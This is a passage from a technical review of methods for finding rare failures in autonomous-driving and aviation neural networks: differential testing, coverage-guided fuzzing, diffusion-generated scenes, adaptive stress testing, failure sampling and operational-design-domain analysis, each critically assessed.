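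Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*₁ × *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*₂ × *f*ₙ(*x*)

where *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, the sum runs over all networks except *j*, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of the unused neuron. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the terms.

The program then computes the *gradient*, which shows how the objective would respond to a small change in each pixel. DeepXplore uses the gradient to adjust the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to adjust the weights. To keep the pictures realistic, Pei and colleagues restrict the changes. Under their lighting restriction, all pixels must become brighter or darker by the same amount, and the average gradient determines whether they brighten or darken.

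Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, all label an image cropped from the shuttle's camera view as a pedestrian, and the program selects C to mislead. The table shows one step, using invented probabilities and Pei and colleagues' settings for images: *λ*₁ = 1, *λ*₂ = 0.1 and a step of 10 grey levels.

| Quantity | Before | Effect of one grey level more brightness | After darkening by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
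| A's probability of "pedestrian" | 0.95 | +0.001 | 0.94 |
| B's probability of "pedestrian" | 0.92 | +0.002 | 0.90 |
| C's probability of "pedestrian" | 0.80 | +0.010 | 0.70 |
| Output of the unused neuron | 0.20 | −0.020 | 0.40 |
| Objective | 1.09 | −0.009 | 1.18 |

Brightening would lower the objective, so the program darkens the picture. If each step had the same effect, C's probability for "pedestrian" would fall to 0.40 after four steps and C would classify the woman as a lamp post, while A's and B's would still be 0.91 and 0.84. The program would then save the picture and move on to the next one.

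Pei and colleagues tried this on 15 networks, three for each of five kinds of data: handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs, driving pictures, PDF documents and Android apps. The networks for PDFs and apps had to recognise malicious files, so the restrictions on changing the inputs were different. For apps, the program could only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app would still work. From 2,000 starting inputs, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, depending on the network, with 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 for the three driving networks. In one example, a network correctly steered left, but steered right into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. On average, the program took about a second on a laptop to find each input that caused a disagreement.

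A success rate above 85% from ordinary driving pictures suggests that almost any picture is close to one on which the models disagree. But the program chooses the lighting to make the models disagree, so the rate does not show that the cars would often go wrong. Pei and colleagues warn against judging image tests by the number of disagreements, because tiny changes to a picture that causes one can produce many more with the same cause.

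### Errors that all the models share

If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore cannot detect it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think such shared mistakes are unlikely in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

Pei and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason for doubt, because all three driving networks were variants of one design by the chip maker Nvidia and were trained on the same Udacity pictures. Their many disagreements show that even such similar networks differ a great deal, but a count of disagreements leaves out the errors they share. If the shuttle's three classifiers all learned from pictures with almost no dark coats at dusk, they could easily all miss the same woman.

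The program requires only that the networks agree on the starting picture, so they may all be wrong about it. If all three call a pedestrian a lamp post, the program will alter the picture to make one of them give a different label. It then records a disagreement in which the odd one out may be right. Pei and colleagues label pictures for retraining by majority vote, which in this case would train the networks on the wrong label. Labels on the starting pictures would prevent this, as they do in DeepTest, and would take modest effort to add.

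Training the networks on different data would help with the shared gaps and speed up the search. When Pei and colleagues compared two digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by a single image, the program found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one in 257 steps on average.

### Neuron coverage as a target for the search

The last term of the objective comes from an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers measure how many lines of code their tests execute, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. This measure is useless for a neural network, since almost every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs executed all of the network's code. They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If a network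 has eight neurons and the tests activate five, coverage is 62.5%.

DeepTest uses the same measure to combine its transformations. It applies two of them to a picture, keeps the result if it activates new neurons, and prioritizes the successful transformations in later attempts. For Chauffeur's image network, 100 original pictures covered 46% of the neurons, and 7,000 altered versions of them covered 75%. The guided search reached 88% with only 254 pictures.

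The benefit of the extra coverage is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on pictures of digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by only a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth (from 871 to 776 in the first run). They consider this worthwhile because the pictures became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixel values differed from the starting picture, and this test allowed only lighting changes. A higher score therefore mostly means that the program brightened or darkened the digits more, which is weak evidence that it found different kinds of error.

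The choice of threshold also matters. With a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' three networks. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random digits covered nearly 100% of another network. Later researchers have proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range into sections and counting the sections that tests reach. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), however, cites doubts about whether raising neuron coverage is a meaningful aim.

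### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Odena and Goodfellow object that neuron coverage treats each neuron separately, so a few inputs exhaust it. They wanted a measure that would keep a long search going, and they built it into a *fuzzer*, a program that makes random changes to inputs and watches for failures. Their fuzzer repeats a simple loop:

1. It chooses an input from a collection, which at first contains only ordinary examples. It favours recent additions, because changing these is more likely to lead somewhere new.
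2. It changes the input at random, for instance by adding noise to an image. The user can limit how far the result may stray from the original example.
3. It runs the network and records the activations of one layer, often the last or the one before it.
4. If the output meets a condition that the user has set, such as an invalid number, it saves the input as a failure.
5. It measures the distance from the new activations to the nearest ones it has stored. If the distance exceeds a limit *L*, it adds the input to the collection.

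Step 5 lets the search build on earlier inputs. If *L* is 1 and the nearest stored activations are 1.5 away, the input joins the collection even though the network handled it correctly, and later changes can start from it. The distance resembles the novelty scores of the first view, but it measures how far an input is from those the fuzzer has already tried. The fuzzer uses it only to guide the search, and identifies errors by checking the user's condition.

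In one test, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a formula deliberately written so that it could produce invalid numbers. None of the images in the dataset triggered the fault. The fuzzer found it in all ten runs, while random search missed it in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. DeepXplore's method would be hard to apply here, because a gradient requires some measure of how close an ordinary output is to an invalid one, and there is no obvious candidate.

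They also compared a classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, as developers do to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images, but for 70% of the images the fuzzer tried, it found a slightly altered version on which they disagreed. Random search found none with the same number of changes. In a third test, the fuzzer got a small language model to produce six of ten forbidden words in 24 hours, while random search got it to produce one.

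These are good results for faults in the software, and an engineer who compresses the shuttle's detector to fit on a cheaper chip would find them useful. The fuzzer is less suited to the wet evening, because random noise does not look like dusk or rain. Other fuzzers use the same loop with different parts. *RobOT* (2021) describes one called DeepHunter, which relies on the finer versions of neuron coverage.

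### Images from generative models

Photoshop filters can add streaks of rain to a picture, but they cannot make the road shine or change someone's coat. DeepRoad (2018) instead used a generative network to change the weather. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) rates DeepRoad's images above DeepTest's but notes that testers must first train the generator. More recent work uses ready-made *diffusion models*, which turn noise into a picture step by step and can follow a written description.

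In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) use such a model to change one feature of a scene at a time. They begin with a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in its lane less than 10 metres ahead. The diffusion model then alters something the requirement does not mention, so the driving network should still comply. The first round replaces the whole vehicle ahead. They then use a second model, which answers questions about pictures, to find what the failures have in common, and the next round varies only that feature. They found that changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, although teal was not on their initial list of colours. The shuttle's engineers could vary the coat in the same way, requiring that the bus brake for anyone in its path.

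Altering an image with a diffusion model can also change the correct answer, because nobody can fully predict what the model will generate. It may widen the road or add a junction. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) check every image for such changes. They wanted to test lane-keeping systems in conditions that their driving simulator could not display, such as other landscapes and weather. Their program intercepts the simulator's camera image, alters it with the diffusion model and passes it to the driving system, whose commands then move the car in the original simulation.

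Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of repainting pictures with a diffusion model. The first gives the model an instruction such as "change season to autumn". The second, *inpainting*, keeps the road pixels and replaces the rest. The third does the same and then retouches the whole picture, guided by the original outlines. A separate network then marks the road in the old and new pictures, and the program discards the new one if the roads differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of the pictures were valid, depending on the method, and inpainting did best. Since a diffusion model takes seconds per picture and may paint consecutive frames differently, they trained a faster network to imitate it during the drive.

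Four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times in 108 simulated drives. Baresi and colleagues report that this is 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions revealed. The repainting added only 2% to the simulation time. In a second simulator with city traffic, it exposed 25 red-light violations and 3 collisions that earlier tests had missed.

The 600 failures average more than five per drive, so many of them probably have a common cause, like Rambo's errors in fog. The method would also need some changes before it could be used for the shuttle. A mask that protects only the road would let the diffusion model paint over a pedestrian, and the result might well pass a check that compares only the road. Baresi and colleagues also leave the physics unchanged, so in their tests a car has the same grip on a snowy road as on a dry one. Whether a generated picture is a valid test depends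 partly on human judgement, and *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had several people assess each one.

Baresi and colleagues have the car drive in a simulator, so they do not need to know the correct steering angle for any image. They count it as a failure if the car leaves the road, but not if it wobbles in a single frame and recovers. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes diffusion models that generate the traffic as well, including one that plans the paths of several vehicles for a chosen level of risk.

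## Searching simulations for the most likely failures

Altering one picture at a time shows whether a model errs, but an error in a single frame often does no harm. The shuttle acts on thousands of frames in a row, and braking or driving on changes what its camera records next. To find the harmful errors, researchers run the whole system in a simulator and search for sequences of events that end badly.

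*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any sequence of events that makes the system break a stated requirement. *Most-likely-failure analysis* means finding the most probable of these sequences, and *failure-probability estimation* means estimating how often the system will fail. Some newer methods aim to generate many different failures, each in proportion to its probability.

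### Requirements, robustness and disturbances

All these tasks need a requirement that a program can check. Engineers often write it in *signal temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to comparisons between measured quantities. In an example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. For the shuttle, a requirement might be that it always stays at least 1 metre from every pedestrian while moving.

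The *robustness* of a run measures how close it came to breaking the requirement. For an "always" requirement, it is the smallest margin at any moment. If the bus must stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian and is 6, 3, 1.4 and 2 metres away at successive moments, the margins are 5, 2, 0.4 and 1, so the robustness is 0.4. If its closest distance is 0.7 metres, the robustness is −0.3, and the negative value means the run failed. The tester can use robustness as a test oracle without labelling anything, because the simulator records everyone's true position.

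Robustness has weaknesses as a guide for a search. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the largest numbers can dominate it. Suppose two aircraft are safe if they are separated by either 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically, and they are 700 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically. Their margins are 200 and −10 feet. Because either separation is enough, the robustness is the larger margin, 200, which does not reflect the loss of vertical separation. Robustness can also change abruptly as a search moves from one run to the next, which makes it hard to minimise.

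A *disturbance* is anything the tester may inject into the simulation, such as a sensor error, a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of direction. The *disturbance model* *p*(*x*) gives a probability density to each whole sequence *x* of disturbances, and engineers build it from data or expert judgement. If *f*(*x*) is the run that the simulator produces from *x*, and *ρ* its robustness, the ideal collection of failures follows the distribution

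*p*\*(*x*) ∝ 1[*ρ*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *r*] × *p*(*x*)

The bracket equals 1 if the robustness is at or below the failure level *r*, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives every safe sequence zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the failures unchanged.

The choice of disturbances also determines whether a failure lies inside the operational design domain. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) say the domain should include some misbehaviour by other people, which the driving system should tolerate. If people behave worse than that, the system has left its domain. But the researchers know of no way to define a domain completely, so the boundary may be vague. A search can easily produce a simulated pedestrian who sprints into the side of the shuttle, and an engineer then has to decide whether the shuttle should have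 handled this.

### Searching for any failure

Most falsification programs try to minimise robustness. They run a simulation, change the disturbances, generally keep changes that lower the robustness, and stop when it falls below zero. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which eight of these programs took part. One task was to make a simulated car with an automatic gearbox reach 120 mph within 20 seconds. Another was to make a simulated F-16 hit the ground within 15 seconds despite its ground-avoidance controller. One of the organisers checked the submitted inputs to confirm the failures.

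The tools differ mainly in how they reduce the number of simulations needed. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours per run, searches a fast approximation and then tries each suspected failure on the original model. If the original does not fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. ATheNA combines robustness with hints from an engineer, such as keeping the throttle high and the brake low in the speed task. Its developers derived these hints by reverse-engineering the models, which would be much harder for the shuttle's neural network.

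A failure with very low robustness may also be very unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that in many applications a thorough search can almost always find a failure, such as an oncoming car swerving into one's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely failure instead of the most extreme one.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a game between the system and an adversary, a second program that controls the disturbances. At each time step, the adversary observes the simulation's state and chooses a disturbance. The system reacts, the simulator moves to the next state, and the adversary receives a reward. This arrangement is called a *Markov decision process*. Over many runs, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the adversary's choices to increase its total reward.

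The reward has three parts:

- At every step before the end, the adversary receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), the logarithm of the probability density of its disturbance *x* in state *s*.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant, usually zero.
- If the run ends safely, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the distance by which it missed a failure.

The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probabilities of independent disturbances multiply. Since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*, the failure with the highest sum of logarithms is also the most likely failure. The miss distance helps at the start of a search, when every run is safe, because it lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from a wide miss.

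In the following invented example, which lasts three time steps, the adversary shifts the position at which the bus perceives a pedestrian. The errors follow a normal distribution, so an error of *k* standard deviations has a log-probability of −*k*²/2 plus a constant. The table omits the constant, which is the same for all three runs.

| Errors, in standard deviations | Sum of log-probabilities | Outcome | Total reward | Total with an extra penalty of 100 for safe runs |
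|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The bus stays 2 metres clear | −2 | −102 |
| 0, 3, 0 | −4.5 | Collision | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −1.5 | Collision | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The three moderate errors together are about 20 times (*e*³) as probable as the single large one, so they give engineers a more relevant failure to study. The table also shows that an algorithm that has found only the large-error collision gets a higher reward for leaving the bus alone (−2) than for causing that collision (−4.5). Lee and colleagues note that the gap between the rewards for failing and for missing must be large enough. Later versions, such as the one in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), include a constant penalty for every run that does not end in failure.

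Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They had the software only as a finished program, so the adversary could not observe its internal state or choose disturbances directly. Instead, it chose the *seeds* that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so replaying them returns the program to any earlier point.

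They chose among seeds with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each branch, the search picks the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N*/*n*), where *Q* is the average reward after that seed, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the seed has been tried there, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for seeds with few trials, which keeps the search from settling on one seed too early. When the search reaches the end of the tree, it picks seeds at random until the run is over.

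They searched for near-collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the results to the development team. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the adversary for failures that occurred only in the new system. The shuttle's engineers could use the same comparison after retraining the detector, to find situations that the old detector handled and the new one does not.

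Other researchers have changed the algorithm or the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, found likelier failures with less effort than tree search. Lee and colleagues' reward is the same for a scratch as for a fatal crash, whereas the reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) depends on severity as well as likelihood.

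### Mode collapse and diffusion-based sampling

An adversary that has learned one way to cause a collision tends to keep repeating it, a problem researchers call *mode collapse*. If the shuttle fails both when it perceives the pedestrian too far to the left and when it perceives her too late, the adversary may produce a thousand collisions of one type and none of the other. An engineer who fixed that weakness might then believe none remained. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the tendency to converge on a single failure as a general drawback of falsification.

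Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample the whole distribution *p*\*(*x*) with a diffusion model. Instead of pictures, their model turns random noise into sequences of disturbances, and it takes the desired robustness as an input. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws sequences from the disturbance model *p*(*x*), runs each one in the simulator and stores it with its robustness.
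2. It trains the diffusion model on these pairs.
3. It sets a threshold so that a fixed share of the latest runs, half in most of the tests, has a robustness at or below it.
4. It asks the diffusion model for new sequences with robustness values between the threshold and the failure level, and runs them.
5. It adds the new runs to the store, sets a lower threshold by the same rule, and retrains the model on the least safe of the stored runs.
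6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

In the shuttle example, the model might learn in early rounds which errors bring the shuttle within 2 metres of a pedestrian, and in later rounds which errors bring it within 1 metre. The model therefore learns from near misses long before the simulations have produced many failures.

Delecki and colleagues compared the samples with 1,000 true failures from *Monte Carlo testing*, which draws disturbances at random from *p*(*x*) until failures occur. In one task, a simulated spacecraft missed its landing pad only about 5.6 times in ten million runs, so the comparison took two billion runs, or 520 days on a single processor core.

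On this task, adaptive stress testing caused a failure in 91% of runs after training, while diffusion-based sampling did so in 67%. Delecki and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of true failures with at least one generated failure nearby. Coverage was 88% for diffusion-based sampling and only 3% for adaptive stress testing. On an F-16 task with 1,200 separate disturbance values per run, coverage was 98% for diffusion-based sampling and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing. The comparison is slightly unfair to adaptive stress testing, which aims at a single most likely failure, but it shows that a method can cause failures in most runs and still miss most of the ways a system can fail.

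The *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a few bell curves to the worst runs, is much faster but also missed many failures in these tests. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar weakness for driving. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method caused failures more often than the diffusion model did, but it produced too many of a rare type and too few of two others.

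In Delecki and colleagues' procedure, only the first batch comes from the disturbance model. The diffusion model generates the later batches, and no step corrects them if their proportions drift from *p*(*x*). The comparison with true failures is therefore essential evidence that the method works, but it is possible only where Monte Carlo testing can find enough failures.

Another way to measure variety is to sort failures into clusters and count the clusters. *Dynasto* (2026) takes this approach with an adversary that learns to disturb other systems during a drive. Also searching over the starting conditions, such as the other vehicles' initial positions, revealed about 22% more clusters. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful starting conditions, did not do significantly better at this than random choice.

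### Reusing one model for many requirements

Diffusion-based failure sampling has to start again for each new requirement. DiffTilt, which Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) present in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, trains a diffusion model once, on pairs of an input sequence *x* and the system's response *y*. It then changes the probability of each pair according to a score *S*, which is higher for runs closer to failure:

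new probability ∝ *p*(*x*, *y*) × exp(*βS*)

The constant *β* sets how strongly the search favours high scores. This method, called *exponential tilting*, changes the original distribution as little as possible for a given rise in the average score.

Suppose one run in a thousand fails, and every failure scores at least 1 point more than every safe run. Tilting with *β* = 10 raises the share of failures to at least 1/(1 + 999 × *e*⁻¹⁰), or about 96%. Real scores do not separate failures from safe runs this cleanly, but tilting still helps if failures tend to score higher.

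The right score is not known in advance, so DiffTilt trains a small network to predict it from the simulations run so far. In each round, DiffTilt uses this network's gradient to steer the diffusion model towards higher scores and generates several candidates. It runs one of them in the simulator, stops if the system fails, and otherwise retrains the scoring network. Because the simulator computes the true response, a wrong prediction by the diffusion model wastes a run but cannot produce a false failure.

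Khandait, Biswas and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, a strong falsification program that approximates the system with linear equations. FReaK did better on the automatic gearbox, where DiffTilt found no violation of three of the ten requirements in ten attempts each. Two of these three concern how long the gearbox stays in a gear. Many different inputs give the same robustness for these two requirements, so the gradient does not indicate how to change the input.

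DiffTilt did better on some longer tasks. In one, neighbouring cars in a line of five must stay more than 7.5 units apart for 50 seconds. DiffTilt found a violation in every attempt, after 10 to 18 simulations on average, while FReaK needed about 110.

These counts leave out the 4,000 pairs of inputs and responses used to train the diffusion model. FReaK needed about 350 simulations for all six requirements on the line of cars, so the training saves simulations only when engineers have many requirements to check on the same system. DiffTilt also stops at the first failure. Its diffusion model was trained on randomly generated inputs, so it keeps the search close to those inputs, which may differ from real traffic conditions.

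### A commercial trucking planner

Most of these experiments used simple controllers that fail fairly easily. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling to a commercial planner, the software that chooses a truck's path and speed. The truck developer Torc Robotics supported the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

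In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the program adds an error to the vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02*x* + 1 lengthwise and 0.00625*y* + 0.2 sideways, where *x* and *y* are the distances to the vehicle in each direction. If these distances are in metres, the typical lengthwise error for a vehicle 50 metres ahead is 2 metres. Warner and colleagues chose these errors as the largest that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring them on a real sensor. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

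In Monte Carlo testing, the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. A simple textbook driver model collided in 40.1% of its runs, so the planner is much harder to make fail.

| | Monte Carlo testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collisions during training | – | 87.7% | 2.4% |
| Runs after training | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
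| Collisions after training | 0 | 94.6% | About 3% (nine runs) |
| Average log-probability of a collision | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

These run counts exclude training. They also exclude the 4,500 runs Warner and colleagues used to try 15 settings of adaptive stress testing, at 300 runs each. The results depended heavily on these settings. For example, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 3%. Even so, both searches produced collisions during their first 1,000 training runs, while 2,000 random runs produced none.

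Neither the 94.6% nor the 3% is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. The higher figure came from an adversary trained to cause collisions, which used sequences of errors that are extremely unlikely under the noise model. Estimating a failure rate would require down-weighting each collision by how much more often the search produces it than the noise model does, and the result would apply only to this scenario and this noise.

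Adaptive stress testing found collisions that were far less probable than those from diffusion-based sampling, even though it is designed to find the most likely failure. Part of the gap may be due to differences in run length, because the log-probability is a sum over time steps up to the collision. Warner and colleagues identify another cause. A collision requires errors that shift the perceived vehicle to the left, but the adversary first shifted it to the right for no purpose. They regard this as a known weakness of reinforcement learning.

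The results for diffusion-based sampling probably reflect short training. Warner and colleagues set the threshold so that the least safe 30% of runs fell below it. If they had followed Delecki and colleagues' stopping rule, about 30% of their final batch would have been failures, not 3%. They also had only 500 random runs and one further batch of 500, whereas Delecki and colleagues used 10,000 runs per round. Warner and colleagues' diffusion model may still have been producing something close to ordinary noise, which would explain why its collisions were so probable and why there were so few.

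### From collisions to causes

Warner and colleagues divided the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling by how hard the truck would have had to brake to prevent them. Four would have required a deceleration above 7 m/s², the most the truck could achieve, and they call these unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

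The division is useful because improving the planner cannot make the truck brake harder than its brakes allow. "Unavoidable" applies only to the final moments, though, since earlier braking might have kept the truck out of that position. The five planner failures also began with a false position for the other vehicle, so better perception might have prevented them too. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) makes a similar distinction by reporting failures on scenarios that a planner could have avoided. On one simulation platform, two learned planners failed in 13% and 18% of these scenarios, compared with 3% and 4% of the scenarios the search started from.

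To find out what the collisions had in common, Warner and colleagues applied *principal-component analysis* to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. This technique finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large set of numbers. Here each pattern is a sequence of position errors, and a collision's sequence is roughly the average sequence plus some amount of each pattern. They described each collision by these amounts and grouped similar collisions together. They then converted the centre of each group back into a sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".

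They found three groups, which differed mainly in the lengthwise errors, while the sideways errors were much the same in every collision. The largest values in the patterns came just before the crash, so engineers can see when an accurate position matters most. When Warner and colleagues replayed the three eigenfailures, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. However, the first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation, so the eigenfailures leave out much of what distinguished individual collisions.

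The analysis can describe only the failures that the search found. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing had mode collapse, so the three groups may be variations on one type of collision. They say diffusion-based sampling found more diverse failures, but nine collisions are too few to establish this. They also could not measure coverage as Delecki and colleagues did, because Monte Carlo testing gave them no true failures for comparison.

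Their tests of whether the results carry over to other situations were also narrow. The trained adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs when they changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction, but these runs were all versions of the same manoeuvre. They did not test whether the collisions would occur on a real road.

The noise model raises a further doubt because it treats errors at different time steps as independent. A badly mounted sensor shifts every reading in the same direction, so a long series of similar errors is normal for that sensor. The noise model gives such a series an extremely low probability, even if each error is small enough to meet the specification. Delecki and colleagues found that constant shifts of this kind made their simulated spacecraft miss its landing pad. A truck whose sensors meet the specification could therefore be less safe than Warner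 and colleagues' argument implies.

Their noise can shift the other vehicle's detected position but can't make the detector miss the vehicle. A search limited to such shifts would not reproduce the shuttle's failure on the wet evening, when its detector finds nobody.

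## The view that corner cases are rare combinations of operating conditions

In the third view, a corner case is a combination of operating conditions that seldom occurs in ordinary driving, such as dark clothing at dusk in heavy rain. Engineers who hold this view start with the operational design domain, because a search for failures does not show which conditions it never reached. They describe the domain by attributes such as light, rain and clothing, divide each attribute into a few values, and treat every combination of values as a cell that needs testing.

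Other people can check the coverage of this kind of testing. If the shuttle's engineers give a safety assessor 10,000 pictures, she cannot easily tell what is missing. If they also give her a table with the number of pictures in each cell, she can see that the wet-evening cell is empty and ask them to fill it. However, the table covers only the conditions that someone listed when describing the domain.

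### Attribute lists and ontologies

*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) arranges attributes in a hierarchy with three top-level groups. Scenery elements, such as lanes, junctions and road signs, stay in place. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each group divides further. For example, a drivable area has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface.

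Engineers who include an attribute also include everything below it in the hierarchy. If the shuttle's description just says "rainfall", it covers cloudbursts. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, ISO expects the description to say so, with a limit of 2.5 millimetres per hour. A limit can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain, or depend on another attribute. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

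*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* calls the list of parameters and their ranges the *taxonomy* and the relations between them the *ontology*. Other researchers use "ontology" for the whole structured description. In testing, the relations rule out impossible cells, such as heavy rain on a dry road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that a traditional ontology cannot express that summer is usually warmer than winter, so it adds probabilities.

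Engineers also need to decide which attributes to list. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a checklist produced by a risk analysis, with over 1,000 entries for things that can make an image hard to interpret. The checklist is a good source of ideas for attributes, but nobody can test every combination of its entries. Even if each entry were only present or absent, 1,000 of them would give 2^1000 cells.

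### Corners of an aircraft's domain

Road-vehicle engineers mostly use the domain to write test scenarios, but Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) use it to decide what data a model needs. They wrote *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* as a basis for guidance that the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were preparing. They sort the domain's parameters into environmental ones (such as temperature or image blur), operational ones (such as altitude and speed), and system health (such as whether the model must still work after a sensor fails).

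One version of this view stays close to the geometric meaning of "corner case" but distinguishes two kinds. A *feasible corner case* lies at a vertex of the domain. An *infeasible corner case* combines extreme values that the domain allows separately but not together. For example, if a shuttle's operator forbids top speed in the heaviest rain, that combination is an infeasible corner case.

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a model used during take-off. The component that contains the model has to handle speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. On a chart of speed against altitude, these conditions form an irregular pentagon. In the example, there is too little data from below sea level to train the model, so the engineers restrict it to altitudes of zero and above. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet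 is then outside the model's domain, but it is still a feasible corner case for the component, which has to handle it some other way.

Kaakai and colleagues also warn about data that look normal because of a mistake. An aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is outside the take-off domain, but if a faulty conversion turns 20,000 into 2,000, the record falls in the middle of that domain. A count of records per cell would include this record without revealing the error.

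Under the geometric definition, a domain with an oval boundary has no feasible corner cases because it has no vertices, as the paper notes in a footnote. Whether a condition counts as a corner case can therefore depend on how the engineers draw the boundary, even if the model handles the condition equally badly either way.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can usually state the range of an aircraft's speed, but they may not know which combinations of speed, altitude and weather belong together. *Defining Operational Conditions*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), therefore derives the domain from recorded conditions:

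1. The engineers separate recorded conditions that belong to the domain from those known to lie outside it. They set some of the inside conditions aside for step 6.
2. The program merges repeated recordings of the same condition, so that a thousand readings from one parked aircraft count only once. It also scales the parameters to comparable ranges.
3. Each remaining inside condition becomes an *anchor*, *a*. The program gives every other condition *x* an affinity to this anchor, exp(−½ Σ (*x*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²/*v*ₖ), where the sum runs over the parameters *k*. The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The widths *v*ₖ are large where anchors are close together and small around isolated ones, so a single odd recording adds little to the domain.
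4. The program combines the affinities to all the anchors into one value, 1 − Π(1 − *α*ᵢ), where *αᵢ* is the affinity to anchor *i* and Π means that the brackets are multiplied together.
5. If a condition known to be outside still has too high a value, the program shrinks the widths of the anchor that contributes most, and repeats this until the value is low enough.
6. It sets a threshold so that only a chosen share of the conditions from step 1, such as 10%, fall below it. Everything at or above the threshold counts as inside.

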